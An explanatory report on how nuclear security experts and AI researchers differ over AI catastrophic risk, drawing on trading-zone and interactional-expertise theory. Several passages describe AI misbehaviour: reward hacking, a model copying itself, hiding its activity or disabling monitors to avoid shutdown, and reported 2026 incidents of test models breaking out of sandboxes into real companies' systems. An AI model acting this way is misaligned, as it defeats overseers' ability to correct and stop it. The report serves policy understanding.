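# Why nuclear security experts and AI researchers often talk past each other on catastrophic risk

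## Who are the two groups, and what do they disagree about?

Nuclear security experts and AI researchers both study technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. Nuclear security experts have worked on weapons, treaties and reactors since 1945, and they know in fair detail what a nuclear explosion does. AI researchers build and test computer systems whose abilities change from month to month, and many of them warn that such systems could one day wipe out humanity. That warning often sounds vague or impossible to test to nuclear specialists, while many AI researchers think the specialists are answering a different question. Governments take advice from both groups and must decide which dangers to address first with money, laws and treaties.

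### Nuclear security experts

Nuclear security experts have quite different jobs. Deterrence strategists study how the threat of retaliation prevents an attack. Arms controllers negotiate limits on weapons and argue for new limits. Inspectors visit nuclear sites and check that states have declared all their nuclear material and put none of it into bombs. Weapons scientists design warheads and keep ageing ones reliable, while military operators look after the missiles, submarines and bombers and train to launch them. Reactor engineers work to prevent accidents at power plants, which may have nothing to do with war.

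Official usage is narrower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects nuclear sites, defines nuclear security in its glossary as preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it. A shorter IAEA definition names theft and sabotage. The agency classes accidents under nuclear safety and checks against the spread of weapons under safeguards. By these definitions, a guard at an enrichment plant works in nuclear security but a deterrence theorist does not. The rest of this report uses the term in its broad sense, which includes all the jobs above.

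Nuclear security experts disagree with one another about nuclear weapons. George Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, the American force that ran the bombers and land-based missiles, reviewed the US war plan target by target as the Cold War ended. The plan assigned about 10,000 weapons to 12,500 targets. In a 1999 speech that Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts, Butler said that much of what he had taken on faith was wrong, simplistic, fragile or "simply morally intolerable". Many strategists and officers still believe that the threat of retaliation has kept the peace between the great powers. The disagreement continues over present policy. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* argues that more nuclear weapons would make nobody safer, while the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals.

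Nuclear security experts also hold different views of AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) calls AI and nuclear war two "existential challenges" that governments can no longer handle in isolation. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, told Angry Planet that AI might solve the world's problems or create worse ones, and that cutting it off entirely would also be a problem. *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (Jones, 2025) urges nuclear policy experts to help govern AI before the technology gets too far ahead of them.

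### AI researchers

AI researchers build, test or study advanced AI systems. Many work for the companies that make the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities or government institutes. Some try to make models more capable, others try to make them safe, and people move between the two.

AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, even at the top of the field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio take the danger seriously, while LeCun has dismissed it for years. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a takeover would need, and that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. Many researchers hold views somewhere in between. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning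 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance to extinction or something similarly severe.

Others care most about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination in automated decisions. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that public debate focuses on either these present harms or extinction, and overlooks the disasters in between that security officials would have to deal with.

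### The ideas each group works with

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the damage from retaliation would outweigh any gain. The defender needs weapons that would survive a first strike, and the attacker has to know this and believe that the defender would really use them. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that armed forces had existed to win wars, but that now their "chief purpose must be to avert them". Deterrence becomes less stable when a state doubts that its weapons would survive. Such a state may plan to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, calls this posture destabilising.

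Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the orders. Satellites and radars report a launch, officers judge whether the report is real, a national leader decides, perhaps within minutes, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. The system must carry out a legitimate order at once and never launch a weapon without one, but measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current model or simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis. Nobody can fully test it, so nuclear specialists too have to reason about an event they cannot rehearse.

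The central term for AI researchers is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Engineers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model produces answers or actions, a scoring process rewards the better ones, and a great many small adjustments make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task. It may also behave well in training but differently in situations that training never covered. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that nobody can yet align such models reliably and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", as Nolan reports.

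Misuse is harm that people do using AI. A terrorist might ask a model for help with a pathogen, or a hostile state might automate its break-ins to power grids. The AI may be doing exactly what its user wants. Security specialists recognise this danger easily because it involves an adversary with a motive. Much of their work is keeping dangerous materials away from such people, which is harder to do with AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records a meeting of nuclear and AI specialists, notes that a wider variety of actors could misuse AI systems than fissile material, even where developers have put safeguards in place.

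Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It can happen without any person intending harm. A badly aligned system with enough skill could copy itself elsewhere, hide its activity or disable the programs that monitor it, because a shutdown would keep it from its goal. People could also lose control gradually, by handing over decisions until they cannot take them back. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into the systems of real companies. The two AI companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan. These incidents were not loss of control in the full sense, because people could still investigate and intervene.

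Catastrophe and extinction differ enormously in size, though CNAS finds that public debate often treats the words as interchangeable. In the main forecasting study of these risks, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which would be more than 830 million of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out or falls below a tiny population, such as 5,000. A nuclear war could be the worst event in history and still leave billions of survivors. CNAS itself sorts crises instead by whether states can cope with them, so a financial meltdown can count as a catastrophe.

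### The claim at issue

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

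The sentence gives no probability, no date and no account of how AI would kill everyone, and a reader can agree that the risk deserves attention without thinking it likely. It also compares AI with nuclear war, the danger nuclear specialists know best, and some of them found the comparison poor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* accepted that AI needs an urgent response but objected to a "misleadingly simple analogy" with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It proposed a comparison with nuclear winter instead, the uncertain chain of smoke, cold and failed harvests that might follow a nuclear war.

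However, some people who work on nuclear risk also signed the statement, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs; Christine Parthemore, who heads the Council on Strategic Risks and its centre on strategic weapons; and Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for research on nuclear winter.

By late 2026 some laboratory researchers were making the claim much more bluntly. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger, warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed, putting the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI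 could kill all humans*, printed both statements and conceded that outsiders cannot validate such warnings. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk.

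Critics suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations. That motive fits Coxon poorly. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. The article also describes a clash between AI researchers and the Pentagon, whose chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had dismissed the fears as a "doom loop". Michael's opinion is poor evidence of what nuclear specialists think. He is a former Uber executive who leads the military's push to adopt AI and helped conduct its failed contract talks with Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

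In a broader survey of security professionals from the same month, *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 practitioners and experts, most of them current or former US government staff. The respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the top threat from advanced AI, but 87 percent also gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Only some of the respondents specialise in nuclear policy, more than nine in ten had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the study. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that security professionals as a class cannot take warnings about losing control of AI seriously.

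### Three possible explanations

Where the groups do disagree, there are three possible reasons, and each may be partly true.

The two groups may misunderstand each other. At the Federation of American Scientists meeting, several speakers described a "translation problem": policymakers often do not know what current models can do, and AI developers often do not know how nuclear operations and crisis decisions work. The groups' terms also vary in meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "doom" means literal extinction to some AI researchers and includes the collapse of civilisation for others. When Jones writes about loss of control, the outcome he names is the unintentional use of nuclear weapons, while Hubinger has a different outcome in mind. If misunderstanding were the only cause, agreeing on definitions and talking at length would remove most of the dispute.

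The two groups may also be studying different dangers. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. This kind of danger does not require an AI with aims of its own. Biddle, a journalist, complains that the technology world neglects such cases in favour of imaginary doomsdays. Kimball similarly worries that leaders will have less time to think, that officers will trust a machine's output over their own judgment, and that autonomous weapons will strike nuclear sites. An AI researcher can accept that all these dangers are real and still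 fear superintelligence more. Both groups could then be right about their own subject and disagree only about priorities.

Or they may disagree about facts, such as whether AI systems could acquire the means to kill everyone, whether they would ever act to that end, and whether people would notice in time to stop them. Analysts at RAND, the research organisation where much of deterrence theory took shape, came to such questions as sceptics. Marks and Biddle interpret the break-ins of summer 2026 very differently. Marks counts it as a reason for alarm that models hacked into real companies though nobody had asked them to. Biddle compares the tests to a guided missile that veers off course after humans launch it, a frightening malfunction with no intention behind it. Shared definitions will not settle that disagreement. Two careful people could agree on what extinction means, agree to discuss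 only AI that escapes human control, and still put the chance at one in ten and one in ten thousand.

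## How do specialists who do not share a language work together?

Two groups of specialists can work together usefully even if they disagree about what counts as proof or what their words mean. Physicists did so for most of the twentieth century. Historians and sociologists of science have developed a theory of how they managed it, and an experiment that tests whether an outsider understands a group of experts.

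The theory addresses a problem that Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, raised in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that scientists work inside a paradigm, which includes a shared picture of what the world contains, what laws it obeys and how to find out about it. A scientific revolution replaces one paradigm with another. Followers of Newton and of Einstein both spoke of mass, for example, but only Einstein's kind of mass could turn into energy. Kuhn called such theories incommensurable, meaning that nobody can fully translate one into the terms of the other.

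In *Trading with the Enemy*, the historian Peter Galison describes how his research on physics laboratories conflicted with the idea that different standards cut people off from one another. Experimenters did not seem to change their practices much when special relativity arrived in 1905. Their standards for deciding that an effect was real differed from those of theorists, and the people who built the instruments had a third culture. At first this made the puzzle worse, because the idea implied that theorists and experimenters in the same year should have understood each other no better than Newton's followers understood Einstein's. Yet they cooperated all the time.

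### Trading zones

Galison found a better model in the work of linguists who study border regions, where people with different languages and values trade without first settling their differences. Suppose two people swap a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be sacred to one and an ornament to the other, but they only have to agree that the swap is acceptable. Galison calls this incomplete coordination, and a setting where it happens a trading zone.

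In much of physics, a theorist can use a measurement without knowing all the laboratory procedures that make the experimenter confident in it, and an experimenter can use a calculation without following the whole theory behind it. James Bjorken and Sidney Drell split their textbook on quantum theory into two volumes for this reason. The first, from 1964, taught experimenters the rules for calculating how particles scatter, and the second gave theorists the proofs and the difficult exceptions. Some calculations in the first volume were longer than the proofs in the second, so it was not a simplified version.

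People who trade regularly need a way to talk, so they develop an interlanguage. It may start as a jargon, just a few shared terms. With more contact it can become a pidgin, a restricted language with simple rules of its own. A few pidgins develop into creoles, full languages that children can grow up speaking. Galison took the idea from a study of Police Motu, a pidgin of Papua New Guinea that expanded until people used it for radio programmes. His scientific example is biochemistry, which began as an exchange between biologists and chemists and is now a field students can train in from the start. He also counts diagrams, computer code and laboratory procedures as part of these languages, because they too have rules for combining their elements.

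The development of radar during the Second World War shows the steps in more detail. American physicists who understood electromagnetic theory had to work with radio engineers who knew how to make equipment, because neither group could produce a working radar set alone. The engineers dealt with a complicated component by replacing it on paper with an equivalent circuit, a much simpler circuit that gave the same output for the same input, and ignoring what happened inside the component. The physicist Julian Schwinger, whose job was to find such equivalents for microwave devices, had to learn to calculate in the same way. They could work together without the engineers mastering his field theory or Schwinger learning how factories made the parts.

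The physicists also learned from the exchange. After the war Schwinger applied the engineers' habit to particle collisions, ignoring details that made no difference to the final state. According to Galison, this became the basis of Schwinger's work on renormalisation, which lets physicists get finite and very precise predictions from the quantum theory of light and matter. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga said his radar work in Japan had also mattered to his theory, and both men later won the Nobel Prize. The physicists had more prestige and ran the American programme, but a good part of the method came from the engineers.

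A trading zone can be very small. Around 1990, some mathematicians were trying to count the curves of a certain type on a particular geometric surface, and string theorists had a completely different way of calculating the same number. Neither group could follow the other's reasoning. The physicists got 317,206,375, while two Norwegian mathematicians using a computer program got 2,682,549,425. The Norwegians then found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave the physicists' figure. Each side now had a strong reason to learn what the other was doing, and joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

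Nuclear and AI specialists both estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, but they can't run a test to find out whose estimate is wrong. They would probably do better to start with something smaller that both can check, such as how often a model misreads a simulated radar warning.

Most exchanges of this kind do not grow into a new discipline, and some die out. Galison mentions Korean-English pidgins that disappeared when the fighting in Korea stopped. After 1945 nuclear scientists, engineers and specialists in radiation protection hoped to build a joint field called neutronics, but it more or less vanished too. The radar engineers and physicists worked together because they had a war to win, and the mathematicians and string theorists did so because each group had its own ambitions. These are much stronger reasons than a general feeling that two groups ought to talk.

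### Boundary objects

Groups can also cooperate through something they share but use differently. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment shapes the evolution of species. He needed help from amateur collectors, hired hands, university administrators and other scientists, few of whom shared his theoretical interests.

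The museum's specimens linked these people. A bird skin might be a trophy for a collector, a source of pay for a trapper and a piece of evidence about evolution for Grinnell. Star and Griesemer call such a thing a boundary object. It is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. They distinguish four types:

- Repositories are ordered collections, such as the museum's own store of specimens, from which people can take what they need.
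- Ideal types are simplified descriptions, such as a diagram or the general idea of a species, that fit no single case exactly.
- Coincident boundaries enclose the same area but hold different contents. Collectors and biologists can both use a map of California, for example, though one map shows trails and the other shows zones of animal life.
- Standardised forms make people in different places record the same information.

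The forms worked because Grinnell wrote strict, elaborate instructions on how to collect and label the animals, so a collector who cared nothing for his theory could still supply evidence for it. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". The participants still had to agree about procedure, though, and getting them to follow it took a good deal of work.

Sims suggests in *Boundary objects, trading zones, and stigmergy* that trading zones function partly through boundary objects. Galison compares boundary objects to the vocabulary of a trading language without its grammar. Collections of plants and animals let many people cooperate, but they did not become a discipline as biochemistry did. An incident report about an AI system in a military headquarters could help people cooperate in a similar way. A nuclear officer might look in it for a weakness in the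 chain of command and an AI researcher for a fault in training, even if the two never agreed on what the incident meant.

### Four ways a trade can end

In 2007, the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, together with Michael Gorman, combined these ideas in a single scheme. They asked whether the groups trade willingly or under coercion, and whether the exchange leads towards a single culture or leaves several in place.

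| | Ends in one culture | Ends in several cultures |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | *Interlanguage.* Biologists and chemists create biochemistry. | *Fractionated.* Collectors and scientists at the Berkeley museum share specimens but keep their own aims. |
| **Coerced** | *Subversive.* One culture takes over from another, as when McDonald's spreads its way of eating. | *Enforced.* Galley slaves row for masters whose culture they never join. |

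Real cases can move between the cells or fall between them. Physicists and engineers working on wartime radar cooperated, but under military pressure and with unequal authority. Nuclear and AI specialists mostly seem to belong in the upper right cell, because neither group is likely to absorb the other. They could move down if a government ordered AI companies to supply what its military wanted.

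The upper right cell also includes people who learn another group's language without learning to do its work. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often depend on this ability, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

### Interactional expertise

Collins and Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and developed the distinction further in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialism, such as designing a warhead or training a language model. Interactional expertise is fluency in the specialism's language, which a person can have without being able to do the work. A contributory expert normally has both kinds, though some are poor at explaining what they know.

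In one of Collins and Evans's cases, government scientists had to advise sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after radioactive rain from the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident fell on the hills there. The farmers were contributory experts on their own animals and land. Collins and Evans think the scientists lacked interactional expertise, meaning they did not understand enough about sheep farming to take in what the farmers could tell them. As in this case, the more prestigious group often has to learn the other group's language.

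Collins had come across interactional expertise in his own life. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations, build their equipment or contribute to their papers, but he found he could keep up a conversation about physics with them over lunch.

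*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) includes part of an argument from 2000 that shows how far this went. Collins was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise enough, and that the new instruments would reach the required sensitivity simply because they were four kilometres long. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for increasing the laser light in the instrument. It had not, although the large instruments would. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement might produce new noise, and Barish agreed that it might, but he expected a tedious technical problem rather than a fundamental one. Collins had borrowed much of his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he understood it well enough to ask the right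 follow-up question.

### The imitation game

Collins and Evans needed a better test of fluency than a sociologist's own account of an argument, so they adapted the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. A judge from the expert group sends written questions to a real member of the group and to a pretender, then compares their answers and tries to identify the pretender. If judges cannot do so, the pretender has shown interactional expertise.

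*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a first trial in which a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions. Collins, who is not a physicist, and a second gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the dialogue to remove obvious signs of style, so the trial tested only whether Collins could discuss the physics in words.

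The Cardiff researchers also had colour-blind people play the game by pretending to have normal colour vision. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' finding that judges could not tell them from people who see colour. The researchers' explanation was that colour-blind people spend their whole lives talking with people who see colours, and learn from them which reds clash and which greens look sickly. Sighted people have much less practice talking with blind people. According to Cardiff University, sighted people in the trials passed as blind only about 15 percent of the time, while blind people did much better at passing as sighted.

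In 2015 Collins took a harder version of the physics test. He had attended only about one meeting a year for the previous three or four years and wanted to know how much he had forgotten. This time there were eight questions, and other people answered them too: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same university department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals Collins reports.

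| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists familiar with the research | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

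The specialists marked Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the other physicists. As a group, the other physicists barely beat the social scientists, even though one of them had attended the specialists' seminars and read their papers for review committees. If this holds elsewhere, a career in reactor physics will not make anyone fluent in machine learning, and a physics degree will not prepare an AI researcher to follow an argument about deterrence. The two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone nearly the same mark. A minister who has to choose between a nuclear specialist and an AI researcher may have similar trouble judging who knows more.

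The test involved very few people, and Collins was the only pretender with ten years of preparation. But it shows how quickly fluency can go out of date. One question was why anyone would build a detector underground. Collins thought of changes in air density caused by the wind and was sure that the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but they had since concluded that faint seismic ripples in the ground mattered far more. AI systems change from month to month, so a nuclear specialist who spent a year at an AI laboratory could fall behind much sooner.

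### What counts as fluency?

Critics have asked how much someone must know to count as having interactional expertise. The 2002 definition required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with specialists and analyse their work sociologically. In *On interactional expertise* (2004), Selinger and Mix objected that the category put activists, journalists and science administrators on the same level, and so risked losing its value. By contrast, Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argued in 2014 for keeping a broad definition of this kind, so that more people could contribute to scientific decisions.

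Collins and Evans now prefer a strict definition of expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* uses the dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as a test case. Some parents believed the vaccine had caused their children's autism. They cared deeply and read a great deal, but they had not spent time among the researchers, so they could not tell which papers the specialists took seriously. A definition that makes these parents experts on vaccine safety is too loose. Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a person has spent talking with the specialists, and whether the person knows without being told which publications the specialists ignore.

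The second question can be hard to answer even for a good reader. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, published a paper that claimed to link his early results with bursts of gamma rays. It looked like an important discovery. Collins asked around and found that he was the only person who had read it, because the physicists no longer trusted Weber. Nearly twenty years later the paper still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server. A nuclear specialist who reads about AI risk at home faces the same difficulty, because a paper that nobody in the field believes can look like a careful one. Specialists can be wrong to ignore a paper, but fluency still includes knowing what they think of it.

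### Is talk enough without practice?

Collins and Evans defend what they call the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that a person who has learned only the language of a field can, in principle, do as well as a full expert in any test that uses language alone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued that understanding depends on having a body and using it. Collins and Evans reply that this is true of a society but not of each person in it. There could be no language of tennis if nobody played, but someone who cannot hold a racket could learn it from the players. They admit that they did not really believe the hypothesis when they began testing blind people, and that the results surprised them.

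A later experiment casts doubt on those results. In *The Modified Imitation Game* (2021), Arsal, Suss and colleagues asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read the descriptions one at a time and decided which were genuine. They were right in 4,206 of 7,072 decisions, or about 59 percent. On a scale where zero means guessing, blind judges scored 0.94 at spotting sighted pretenders, which fitted the Cardiff findings. But sighted judges scored 0.67 at spotting blind pretenders, although the theory predicted a score near zero.

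Differences between the two experiments may explain some of this. In the new version, the judges could not ask their own questions, and everyone had to talk about crossing a street, where sight matters a great deal. Most of the blind participants had never been able to see. But Arsal and colleagues point out that the Cardiff analysis treated repeated results from the same participants as independent, which can make evidence look stronger than it is. The safest reading is that people can learn a lot through talk, but perhaps not everything, and that they are likely to miss some of what experts know from direct experience. An officer who has stood watch in a missile silo may know something that an AI researcher could not learn in conversation.

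The same experiment included sighted professionals who teach blind people to get around safely. They scored 0.68 at recognising sighted pretenders, against 0.44 for other sighted judges, but the difference could have been due to chance. Working alongside a group may not be enough to learn its language well.

*Spot the physicist*, the Physics World review of *Rethinking Expertise*, objects that the game bans mathematics, which an experimenter in the field had told the reviewer was central to the work. The reviewer would also rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a fluent sociologist. The 2015 trial partly answers this, because physicists from neighbouring fields did poorly on questions about gravitational waves. But a referee may have to check a calculation, and Collins could not have done that.

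Collins did not think his argument with Barish should affect how anyone built the detectors, because Barish had to make the decision and take responsibility for it. An AI researcher who becomes fluent in deterrence can therefore ask good questions about a launch procedure without gaining the right to help decide it. The same limit applies to a nuclear strategist at an AI company.

### Can trade hide a conflict of interest?

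Trade is often neither voluntary nor fair, though the word suggests both. People can trade without agreeing on the purpose of what they exchange, which makes cooperation easy but also lets one side use what it gets against the other's wishes. For example, an AI company might let government specialists test a model and then cite the test as proof that the model is safe, although the specialists had looked at only one danger. Both sides would have got something, but whether to release the model would still be an open question, and the public might not notice.

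Galison accepts that power matters but argues that the idea is still useful. The radar engineers had less authority than the physicists but still changed how the physicists thought. He also describes Boyd Fuller's research on disputes over water in the Florida Everglades. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests wanted incompatible things, and some of their early meetings "exploded". Eventually they negotiated over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water, without giving up the values that divided them.

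These examples show that groups with unequal power or opposed interests can trade, but not that the result is fair or that the participants represent everyone who will bear the consequences. The parties in the Everglades at least knew they were in conflict. The risk is greater when specialists mistake a disagreement about interests for a problem of vocabulary and try to solve it with a glossary.

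### What the theory predicts for nuclear and AI specialists

If the theory is right, nuclear and AI specialists should be able to work together while still disagreeing about extinction risk, as long as each side needs something specific from the other. A specialist in nuclear command and control may want to know how often a model gives a confident wrong answer. An AI researcher may want to know which wrong answers a duty officer would catch. The prediction would be wrong if projects with a clear exchange like this kept stalling until the participants agreed about extinction risk, or if meetings where neither side needed anything from the other produced just as much lasting work.

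If the theory is right, specialists become fluent in another field's language through long conversation rather than through reading or general scientific ability. To test this, researchers could compare nuclear specialists who have spent a year among AI researchers with equally able colleagues who have only read about the subject. Both groups would pretend to be AI researchers in an imitation game judged by real AI researchers. If the readers did equally well, that would be evidence against the theory. A second trial, with AI researchers pretending to be nuclear specialists, would show whether either group understands the other better. The specialists who spent the year among AI researchers should also do worse if they are retested a year after returning to their old jobs.

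The game could also help separate misunderstanding from real disagreement. If nuclear specialists could explain the argument that AI may cause human extinction so well that AI researchers took them for colleagues, yet still considered extinction extremely unlikely, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation of their doubts. If their estimates moved much closer to those of the AI researchers as they became fluent, misunderstanding would look more important. But people who choose to spend a year at an AI laboratory may already be worried about AI, and they may adopt the researchers' beliefs while learning their language. A fair trial would require choosing the visitors at random, recording their estimates before and after the year, and sending some AI researchers to spend the year with the nuclear specialists.

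## Do the two groups mean the same things by the same words?

Nuclear and AI specialists share many words, such as "safety", "control" and "verification", but often mean different things by them. Suppose an AI developer tells an arms control official that the company has verified its new model. The official may think that outside inspectors looked for anything the company had hidden, when the developer only means that the company's own engineers checked the model against its design. They could finish the meeting without noticing the misunderstanding.

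Nuclear specialists have not agreed on all of these terms among themselves either. The IAEA (2022) combined safety and security in one glossary but issued it as an interim edition. People still use several terms differently, particularly in nuclear security, according to the IAEA's *what is meant by a cliff edge effect*. The agency's separate glossary for safeguards inspections includes some words that are common in other fields but have a specific meaning for inspectors (IAEA, *Publications*).

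The table below compares eight words. Several of the nuclear meanings come from an essay that Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) meeting in February 2026. Most of the AI meanings come from the FAS report *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants. Because FAS is a security organisation, the report partly describes AI usage from the outside.

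| Word | Meaning in nuclear work | Source | Meaning in AI work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing accidents | IAEA | Preventing accidents, resisting attackers or keeping an AI system from acting against people, depending on the speaker | Federation of American Scientists, May |
| Security | Preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts | IAEA | Protecting AI systems from misuse, manipulation and copying | Federation of American Scientists, May |
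| Safeguards | Checks that states have not put nuclear material into bombs | IAEA | Measures that make a model harder to misuse | Federation of American Scientists, February |
| Control | Authority over the use of weapons, or, in "arms control", negotiated restraint between nuclear-armed states | Federation of American Scientists, February | People's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system | Federation of American Scientists, May |
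| Threat | A hostile state or terrorist group | Federation of American Scientists, May | Someone who misuses AI, or possibly an AI system itself | Federation of American Scientists, May |
| Verification | Accounting for a country's nuclear material and checking that none has gone to unknown uses | Federation of American Scientists, February | Checking that a system meets its design requirements | Federation of American Scientists, May |
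| Proliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Federation of American Scientists, February | The spread of AI tools to states, companies, criminals and others | Federation of American Scientists, May |
| AI | Anything from software that predicts repairs to a system that could launch weapons | Federation of American Scientists, February | Often general-purpose models, and sometimes future systems far more capable than people | Federation of American Scientists, May |

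A glossary could clear up some of these differences, but verification and proliferation also work differently in practice in the two fields. Panda points out that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA can use physics to estimate roughly how much uranium or plutonium counts as a "significant quantity", and inspectors can then account for it. AI has no such threshold. Computing power matters, but so do data, training methods and model design, and private companies are central to making and distributing the chips. A nuclear specialist who hears a proposal to verify an AI treaty may wrongly assume that inspectors would have something equally definite to count.

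The word "AI" probably causes the most confusion. Participants at the February meeting listed eight ways to use AI in nuclear work, including weapons research, maintenance, early warning and advice to a president. They thought research might be one of the less risky uses, while advice on decisions could be extremely dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that people should name the system, its job and the human role before they judge the risk. Two specialists who argue about "AI in nuclear weapons" without doing this may not actually disagree.

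### A formula for risk

Security specialists also have a standard way of thinking about risk that many AI researchers may not know. American intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security typically combine three factors:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who could cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that would follow. Analysts can break threat down further:

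Threat = Intent × Capability

Because the factors multiply, reducing any one of them reduces the risk. The Federation of American Scientists gives examples from nuclear arms control. Hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other in a crisis, and treaties such as New START aimed to limit the consequences of a war by capping arsenals.

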